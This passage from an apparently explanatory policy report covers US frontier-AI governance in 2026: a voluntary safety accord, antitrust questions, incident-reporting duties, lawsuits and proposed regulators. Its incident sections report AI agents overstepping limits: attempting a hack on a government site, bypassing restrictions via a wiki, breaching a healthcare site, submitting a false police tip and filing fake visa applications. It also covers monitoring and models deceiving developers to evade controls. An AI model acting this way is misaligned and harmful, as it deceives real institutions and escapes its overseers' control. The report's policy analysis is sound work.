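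None of the layers is nearly as enforceable as a CFIUS agreement. CFIUS negotiates from a strong position because the President can block an investment if the companies refuse its terms, and the companies can be fined if they later break them. A developer that refused to sign the accord could still train and release its models. The government could threaten export controls, but it did not tie that threat to the accord.

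### Commercial incentives

Martin thinks the accord's more important weakness is that it does not change what is profitable. He distinguishes between whether the leading companies should slow down and whether they will. A chief executive can believe in more safety work and still put the next billion dollars into a more capable model, because that is what customers pay for. According to figures Martin cites from Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, the company had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, although its revenue had grown more than tenfold to $4.6 billion. A company in that position can't easily move money, staff and computing power into work that brings in no revenue.

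Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center similarly argued in an NPR interview that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. If a safety failure could cost a company more than it gained by releasing a model early, even a purely selfish company would have reason to build the four layers.

The signatories did not present the accord as a complete solution. Zuckerberg called it "a start". Amodei said after the meeting that AI carried "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Signing changed almost nothing for a company that already has most of the layers. But the accord gives employees, investors and journalists a short list of things to ask about, and a company that has publicly endorsed outside audits may find it embarrassing to refuse one.

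### Londoño's more favourable view

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute took a more favourable view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026). He called the framework in many ways a positive step because it charts a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but added that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

This fits his earlier objections to official discretion under the June order and to the secrecy of the framework. The accord, by contrast, is public and doesn't let officials decide which models are dangerous or which customers may have them. A company that has fallen out with the White House can build the four layers without asking for approval.

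Limiting officials' discretion in this way leaves almost all of it to the companies. They decide which evaluator to hire, how much it sees and what counts as fixing a problem. The public cannot settle a disagreement between a company and its evaluator, or even learn that there was one. It is also unclear how the accord fits with the voluntary access framework. A developer could show its model to government testers, private auditors, both or neither, and the four layers do not require it to tell one group what the other found.

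The comparison with the 2023 commitments also counts against the accord. Martin considers the accord similar in spirit but less detailed. It also lacks the precise targets and progress reports recommended by the researchers who scored the earlier commitments. However, its layers concern how a company is organised, which the 2023 text hardly addressed. It should be fairly easy to check in a year whether each signatory has an outside evaluator and an independent board committee.

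### Can rivals agree on safety standards?

The promise to meet regularly raises a legal problem because the signatories include direct competitors. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers usually benefit when companies compete to release better products, so an agreement to slow that competition could be illegal even if the companies' safety concerns were sincere. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department settled a case in which it had accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls.

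The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, distinguishes agreements to restrain innovation from the work of standard-setting organisations. Courts have not generally supported such agreements, though he accepts that a powerful enough threat might change their minds. He also objects on economic grounds that competitors who decide together how much to innovate will choose the amount that maximises their profits, which is almost certainly less than the public would want.

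Courts are much more tolerant of private standards. About 600 private organisations set standards in the United States, for products ranging from electrical wiring to medical devices. Judges assess genuine standards under the "rule of reason", which means they examine a standard's actual effects before condemning it. A challenger generally must show that the group has market power and that its standard limits competition on price or quality. In a case about commercial refrigerators, a court upheld construction standards because they gave manufacturers reasonable requirements to meet in advance and gave states criteria for their own safety rules.

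The main danger is that members will use a standard to shut out a competitor. Makers of steel electrical conduit once organised a vote within the National Fire Protection Association to reject plastic conduit, regardless of its merits, and the Supreme Court allowed antitrust liability. The six signatories could create a similar problem if they wrote an expensive audit requirement that suited their own closed models but was hard for smaller developers or open models to meet. Under the distinction Hovenkamp drew two weeks before the accord, an agreement on how to test a model for hacking abilities would be ordinary standard-setting, while an agreement not to train a larger model before next summer would be much riskier.

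Many possible agreements fall between the two. Hovenkamp thinks members of a standards body may agree not to deploy a product that the body has identified as unsafe. If the companies set the limit low enough to cover all their next models, that agreement would amount to a pause.

In his September essay, Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that developers could work together on safety. Trump did not say whether he agreed. Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly be read as a signal that federal enforcers would not challenge such cooperation. That signal would be unreliable, because a President can't suspend the Sherman Act by signing a pledge. State attorneys general and private companies can also bring antitrust cases, and a private plaintiff that wins can collect three times its losses.

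Andrew Ferguson, Trump's chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Critics of corporate power agreed with him. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a "ruse". The law professor Zephyr Teachout made an unusual argument in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that a special AI regulator would free the industry from laws that apply to everyone else, as would immunity from collusion laws and a ban on state AI laws.

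The developers may not need an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller finds that existing procedures, such as protected voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published the views of unnamed antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan.

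One of these experts raised the harder problem that judges may not be allowed to weigh a loss of competition against a gain in safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. If a court treated a joint slowdown the same way, evidence that the models were dangerous would not be a defense. The companies would have to show that the agreement helped competition, for example by giving customers reason to trust the products.

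### Executive Order 14434

On the same day as the accord, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order was meant to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". This change gave the Commerce Department's testing centre its third name.

The order did not make the accord binding and could not change the wording of existing statutes. Its main practical effect is a risk of confusion, because researchers and some politicians use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than humans. Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, wants to ban superintelligence in that sense. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) therefore explained in *AISN #83* that the accord's title refers to AI in general.

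### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Within seven weeks of the accord, two signatories gave outside evaluators a place inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

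OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay a report. A delay that lasted until after the model's release could matter as much as a redaction, though four organisations are harder to influence than one.

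These arrangements go further than the accord, which does not mention a right to publish. They also improve on it by Martin's standards, because evaluators inside a company can check whether its controls exist and watch for changes between releases, and the public can learn something from their reports. But the arrangements are no easier to enforce. Bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to a bank's records, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR's staff could report a dangerous flaw, but they could not stop a release.

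The only evidence that the accord led to this is the timing, as both companies had just endorsed independent outside assessment. Developers were already using outside testers, and the 2023 commitments had included red-teaming by independent experts. Anthropic also had its own reasons for wanting evaluators inside AI companies, and in November Amodei proposed requiring them by law.

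## Incidents on government systems and the duty to report them

### OpenAI's September disclosure

On September 25, 2026, four days before the accord, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had used several US government websites in "unexpected ways". ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the agents had accessed public information on two SEC websites, as well as Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC credentials, seen private information or changed anything. Most of the activity it had reviewed by then was routine research, with agents looking up public information to answer questions.

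On that description, this was hardly a security breach. But it had happened without OpenAI's knowledge, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), and outsiders were finding other cases. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, found traces of the agents' activity on the open web and concluded that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a simple hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also found agents misusing sites of the Justice and Commerce departments and of five states, though it could not clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI.

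OpenAI said it was notifying organisations when it found that its agents might have affected their systems. Sam Altman admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked" (Ruskin, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Agents Interacted in 'Unexpected Ways' With Government Sites*). The day before, Australia's prime minister had complained at the United Nations that OpenAI had taken months to tell his government about a more serious case, in which agents breached a non-public part of the national healthcare website.

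How quickly OpenAI disclosed an incident depended partly on whether the company classified it as a security incident or as misalignment. OpenAI treated the July hack of Hugging Face as a security incident and said it had disclosed the hack the day after investigating. It later discovered that its agents had used a German wiki to get around restrictions, which it treated as misalignment. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

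### Anthropic's October disclosure

On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described cases in which Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around limits on its data access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic did not name them, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but officials soon identified two of the agencies.

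The first case involved the Philadelphia police. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was carrying out tasks on randomly selected web pages as part of an automated test. On a site that collects tips about unsolved murders, it submitted a false tip, posing as someone who might know about the case. The site flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached the unit that vets such information, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

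The second was the State Department, where an official told Axios that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 applications for temporary visas through a public online form. The department did not process any of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported in July and September. It turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. The Straits Times also listed the White House among the organisations affected, but it may have misunderstood, because Anthropic said only that it had briefed the White House.

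### When the government found out

| Incident | Event | Company's discovery | Notice to the agency | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on SEC sites and Census data | No date reported | No date reported | No date reported | September 25 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |
| Visa applications to the State Department | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |

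Philadelphia's police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days, and 72 of them passed before Anthropic discovered what had happened. A reporting deadline that started at discovery could have shortened only the last nine days. To shorten the first 72, a rule would have to require developers to monitor their agents more closely or keep them off real websites during tests.

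No federal rule appears to have required notice in any of the three cases. Federal cybersecurity rules mostly require organisations to report breaches of their own systems, so the duty falls on the victim. State data breach laws generally apply when someone obtains personal information, and nobody reported that here. Neither kind of rule covers reading a public web page or filling in a public form, even if someone lies on the form.

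The government therefore depended on the companies to examine their own records and report the incidents. Its pre-release testing agreements did not help, because those tests measure what a model can do, while these incidents occurred during the companies' own work. Transluce's findings show that outsiders can sometimes detect an agent from the public traces it leaves, but a single false tip among many on a police website would be almost impossible to recognise.

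A group of members of Congress led by Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had already written to Anthropic in August, after the company's July report on three hacking incidents. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office complained of incomplete answers and asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones in the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed. The office also pressed the company on disclosure to government bodies and the people affected. Anthropic could decline to answer because a letter from individual members is not a subpoena.

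### The White House demand of October 9

The White House responded to Anthropic's disclosure on the same day. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the task force that grew out of Trump's plan for an "AI Force". Jay Clayton, by then both AI czar and director of national intelligence, led the response. The force's co-chairs included Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary.

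The statement made two sets of demands. It told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the organisations involved, and to provide "remediation services" to them and to any Americans its models had harmed. It told all AI companies to:

- disclose incidents involving their models immediately
- remedy any harm
- cooperate with federal and state law enforcement
- put safeguards in place so that the failures did not happen again

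The statement said, "This notification and remediation process is not optional," but it cited no statute, regulation or executive order that made the process compulsory. It called reporting a "critical national security obligation" and referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. This was probably the September accord, whose four layers of controls do not include a duty to report incidents to the government. A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, and the White House identified no legal power behind the demand, so it was in effect a request.

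The statement also set no penalty. It warned that the government would not tolerate late notice or inadequate repairs, and Curi and colleagues noted that it did not explain how officials would enforce this. The task force called the use of government systems "fraudulent", but fraud usually requires intent, and Anthropic seems to have learned about the forms only weeks or months after its models submitted them.

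Even a company that wanted to comply would find the wording hard to follow. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven design choices, including who reports to whom, which incidents count, whether an event must have caused harm or only could have, and how the government enforces the duty. The White House statement named the companies that must report and some of what they must do afterwards, but it did not define an incident or specify which office should receive the reports. OpenAI, for example, could reasonably have been unsure whether to report every agent that read a Census page in an unexpected way.

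Officials had firmer legal tools. They could use a new survey under the Defense Production Act, like the Biden administration's in 2024, to ask about incidents that affect national defence. Ferguson's Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also order companies to answer written questions under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions to children. Either tool would have given companies a defined list of questions, a deadline and a penalty for refusing to answer.

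Developers still had reasons to take the demand seriously. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and the Pentagon is a major customer. But these threats work only if officials find out that a company has hidden something. Officials would probably never have learned about an incident like the one in Philadelphia if the developer had kept quiet.

### California's reporting duty

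California had a binding rule before any of these incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in the Biden order. Its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

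Each of these large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its model weights and responds to serious incidents. Unlike the 2023 voluntary commitments, the framework is binding, so a company that ignores it breaks the law. But the company writes the framework itself and can make it easier to follow by keeping it vague.

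Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
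- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law limits the term to certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

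The false tip and the visa applications do not seem to meet any part of this definition, since nobody was hurt and no disaster was likely. It is also unclear whether a model as small as Haiku 4.5 is above the computing threshold. Even if the law had applied, it would have allowed 15 days to report, and Anthropic told the police nine days after it discovered the tip. California's law would therefore have made little difference to the autumn incidents, though it would matter a great deal in a more serious one.

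European rules have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the European code for general-purpose AI gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Agents posting on a disused wiki do not clearly fit either category. A broader definition would catch more early warnings, but it could also overwhelm a small office with reports of agents that had done nothing dangerous.

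California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report an incident, misleads the public about catastrophic risks or breaks its own framework. The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for companies with billions of dollars in revenue, but the case would be public, and the developer could defend itself before a judge. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, so the public may learn what kinds of incidents occurred but not which company was responsible.

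### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, three weeks before California's law took effect, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies, and it told several agencies to put pressure on the states. The order could not cancel a state law itself, because only Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling can do that.

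The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, including any that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and to withhold some broadband money from states with laws on the list. The order also asked the President's advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws, except on some subjects, such as child safety.

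The federal government would not easily win a lawsuit against California's Act. It could argue that the law burdens commerce between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on the sale of pork, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A free speech argument would be stronger against the requirement to publish frameworks than against the requirement to report incidents. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech. A confidential report to an emergency office about a dangerous incident is much less like a compelled opinion.

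The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would replace conflicting state rules. This could have created the federal reporting duty that was missing in October. But the commission's powers come mainly from the Communications Act, which concerns services such as telephones and broadcasting, and it would struggle to show that they cover how a company tests a model.

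By then, the administration wanted developers to disclose incidents immediately, but its policy was to challenge state laws that required disclosure. Some bills in Congress would create a federal reporting duty. If a court struck down California's Act before one of them passed, developers would be left with only a White House statement, which, unlike the Act, carried no penalties.

States continued to act on AI risks. In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to set up an expert panel to consider measures including a "kill switch" for rogue agents. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face hack, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating it.

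### The state attorneys general's suit against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida filed a similar suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The complaints say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

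The suit shows what a state can do without a specialised regulator, though it doesn't concern the incidents on government systems. If the court rejects OpenAI's early attempts to dismiss the case, the attorneys general can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. A company could leave many of Casar's questions unanswered, but it risks serious penalties if it defies a court order to produce evidence. The states can also seek fines and a court order to change the product. A settlement could go further and require regular reports or an outside monitor. In 1998, for example, 46 states settled with the largest tobacco companies, which agreed to restrict their advertising and make millions of internal documents public.

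General consumer protection laws are also harder for the federal government to challenge than laws written for AI. The December order targeted AI laws, and its proposed exception for child safety would make it awkward for the government to oppose a case that is largely about children.

But an attorney general usually sues after people have been hurt, and has to prove that a company broke an existing law. Such a lawsuit is poorly suited to a test model that files a false police report, because the company did not mislead any customers. The case against OpenAI may take years, and the company will release many new models in that time. A ruling would bind only OpenAI, although other developers would probably study it.

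### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12 Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a more ambitious suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

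Unlike the attorneys general, the nonprofits want a court to act before the worst harm occurs, which is the main purpose of a safety regulator. California's unfair competition law lets judges order a company to stop a practice, but private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property because of it. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted staff and resources to respond to the practice. The nonprofits might meet it this way, but they would still have to connect their own costs to what each company did.

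If the plaintiffs won, the harder problem would be the remedy. Someone would have to decide which models were too advanced, what evidence of safety would be enough to resume work, and who would check it. A court could appoint experts, but it would be designing a licensing system from one case, without authority from the legislature or a permanent technical staff. Its order would also apply only to the defendants, so a company outside the case, such as Moonshot AI, could continue its work.

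## Proposals for a regulator created by Congress

The nonprofits suing in San Francisco want a judge to block frontier development. Congress could instead give an agency the power to decide which models may go ahead, as some members have proposed. By September 2026, legislators had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. An earlier bill, from 2024, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power, but it never became law.

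Three plans dominated the debate in 2026. They differ most in what a developer may do before the government has reached a decision.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme

In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had chaired Altman's 2023 hearing, introduced a bill to make testing compulsory. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would assign this testing to the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and is used to handling secrets.

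The department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Every developer of a system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part, from when it took steps to begin the training run. On request, it would have to hand over the system's code, training data, weights and design details. Testers would try to get around the safeguards with techniques at least as good as those they expected real attackers to use. They would then give the developer a formal report on the risks.

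A developer that refused could not release the model, even as a free download, and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no upper limit. California's law, by comparison, caps fines at $1 million per violation.

But the bill does not set a pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its model even if the testers thought it was dangerous. The programme's main purpose is to collect evidence for Congress. Within 360 days the secretary of energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licences, and update the plan every year. The programme would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

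The text provides no money for the programme, no rules on how officials must protect the weights they receive, and no route of appeal. A developer could presumably contest a fine in court, and the Administrative Procedure Act would probably let it challenge the department's formal decisions. A damning test report would be harder to challenge, because the report alone would not stop the developer from doing anything.

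After a summer of AI accidents, the two senators pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

### Thune's talks on a power to block releases

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had more influence over what the Senate voted on. He said of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

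The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September, but Reuters had learned its main terms from Senate aides and others close to the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised these terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court.

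Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions. Courts normally judge whether a company met its duty of care only after somebody has been hurt, but under the senators' plan an official could check while the model was still in development.

A power to block also differs from a licence because the developer can release the model unless the agency acts, rather than having to wait for approval. The senators' plan would therefore delay fewer harmless models, but it would offer little protection if the agency were short of staff or unwilling to act.

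The senators disagreed most about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. Cruz described the talks more narrowly, as covering catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, and did not list cyberattacks, which had caused most of the summer's alarm.

### Sanders's ban and pause

Bernie Sanders went much further on September 3, when he introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar as a sponsor. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. According to MeriTalk, the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place.

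According to the Office of Sen. Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the pause could not end until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would also enforce the ban.

At present, developers can keep releasing models while Congress and the agencies argue. Under this arrangement, delay would prolong the pause, so the companies would press the government to hire staff and write rules. But a President could also influence how long the pause lasted. One who wanted no oversight could end it within a month by appointing a friendly agency head and approving weak rules, while one who disliked the industry could prolong it by leaving the agency unstaffed.

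The definition of superintelligence may cause more trouble than the pause. The summary's definition covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Amodei wrote in November that AI was already surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain", so a court might find that the permanent ban covered models already on sale. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines the term more narrowly, as a system that matches people across most domains, works on its own for long periods and is potentially able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

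| | Hawley and Blumenthal | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Department of Energy | Unsettled, with a possible role for the commerce secretary | New cabinet-level agency |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ computing operations | Most advanced abilities | Superintelligence for the ban, advanced development for the pause |
| Powers | Compulsory testing and access to weights and code | Demand proof of precautions, block a release | Enforce the ban, write rules and review models |
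| If a developer refuses | No release, and at least $1 million a day | Possible order against release | Breach of the ban or pause |
| Appeal | None in the text, so general law would apply | Federal court | General law on challenges to agencies |

### House bills on shutdowns and audits

A bipartisan House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down completely. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, it would generally cover systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency shutdown order up to $20 million a day. Such an order would work only for models on computers the company controls, not for weights people have already downloaded.

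*The Frontier Act*, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is closer to California's law. It defines frontier developers by the computing power they use, and a "frontier AI framework" as a company's documented methods for managing catastrophic risks. LawAI, the institute that published Bullock's memorandum on existing powers, describes federal legislation that would also authorise the Commerce Department's testing centre to oversee private auditors, who would regularly assess whether companies were doing enough to reduce risks.

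In return, the companies would face fewer state rules. Roll Call (2026) reported that a bipartisan House draft from June would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". States could still regulate how people use AI.

### Amodei's November plan

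On November 30 Dario Amodei published his own outline for legislation. He had called for a slowdown in September and had since accepted METR evaluators inside Anthropic, but he still rejected a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. This is a serious gap, because a reader who doubts that companies can build AI safely has more reason to prefer Sanders's pause.

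The plan has five parts and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes most of the details.

Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. They would share the most sensitive information only with evaluators or regulators. These duties would cover internal testing, when Anthropic's models sent the false murder tip and the visa applications.

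Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test the models for biological, cyber and other national security risks and for loss of control. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, internal use or training. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined administrative process instead of making "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". His company had received such a decision by letter on a Friday evening in June.

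All frontier developers would also have to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI had already done so voluntarily, but no rule required it.

The most unusual part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, train and test their own successors without people. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, thinks the industry is one stage short of this, with AI doing most of the work under human supervision. Amodei suggests that a much more capable model should not help build the next one for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Under a 90-day wait, a developer that finished such a model on March 1 could not use it to build the next one until May 30. Its researchers could keep using older models in the meantime, so the wait would slow the cycle without stopping it. They would also have time to study the new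 model before using it to build another.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, during which staff may still use the new model for safety and security research. It also postponed training its next model from November until at least January. Amodei wants a law because a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its entire lead. He estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

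The last part, which Amodei calls pacing, would set thresholds for the whole industry. A developer could not train or deploy a model above a given level of ability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

### Which parts need a regulator

A law can impose a duty without creating an agency. California, for example, has no AI regulator, but its attorney general can sue a company that fails to report an incident. Some of Amodei's five principles depend more than others on officials who can make technical decisions quickly.

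| Principle | What could work without a regulator | What would need one |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | A legal duty that an attorney general enforces | Judging the confidential parts |
| Outside testing | A duty to hire a tester | Licensing testers and blocking a release or a training run |
| Embedded evaluators | A duty to admit them | Deciding who qualifies and settling disputes over access |
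| Speed limit | Voluntary waits such as Anthropic's | Deciding which models are "significantly" more capable and inspecting internal use |
| Pacing | Individual companies' delays | Setting and changing thresholds for everyone |

A court can decide whether a company published a document, but it is poorly suited to deciding, within a day of a training run starting, whether the run should continue. The speed limit would be hard to police because a company would break it on its own computers, and the finished product would show no sign of the violation. Embedded evaluators might notice the violation, but they would need an official to report it to.

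Pacing would demand the most from a regulator and is the least developed part of these proposals. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) is mostly sympathetic to the idea but objects that "no one knows what that means" or how to carry it out. To write a threshold into law, officials would have to measure a model's capability and safety, then decide how much safety is enough for a given level of capability. Existing benchmarks only partly measure capability. Leicht recommends working out the mechanisms now because he expects legislators to turn to a flawed version of pacing after the next scare.

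A statute would at least remove the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying a legal limit rather than agreeing with the others to slow down.

### The capture objection

David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves and keep smaller competitors out. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

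The suspicion is reasonable, because a smaller rival about to reach the frontier might struggle to pay for embedded evaluators and a compliance department. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. Investors apparently did not expect the plan to ruin the company, though the rise could have had other causes.

Amodei (2026) wrote in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had long supported regulation, even when critics accused it of seeking regulatory capture. A better reply to that accusation is that the plan exempts companies that are not near the frontier, so most startups would have nothing to comply with. It would also restrain the leading companies most, because they have powerful new models that they could use to develop the next ones.

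Some critics of the industry share Sacks's premise but draw the opposite conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares. He argued that Amodei should have less power over the outcome, which is a reason for more public control. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The coalition asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards and to make independent audits compulsory. Amodei agrees that "no one should trust self-regulation" as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can endanger the public.

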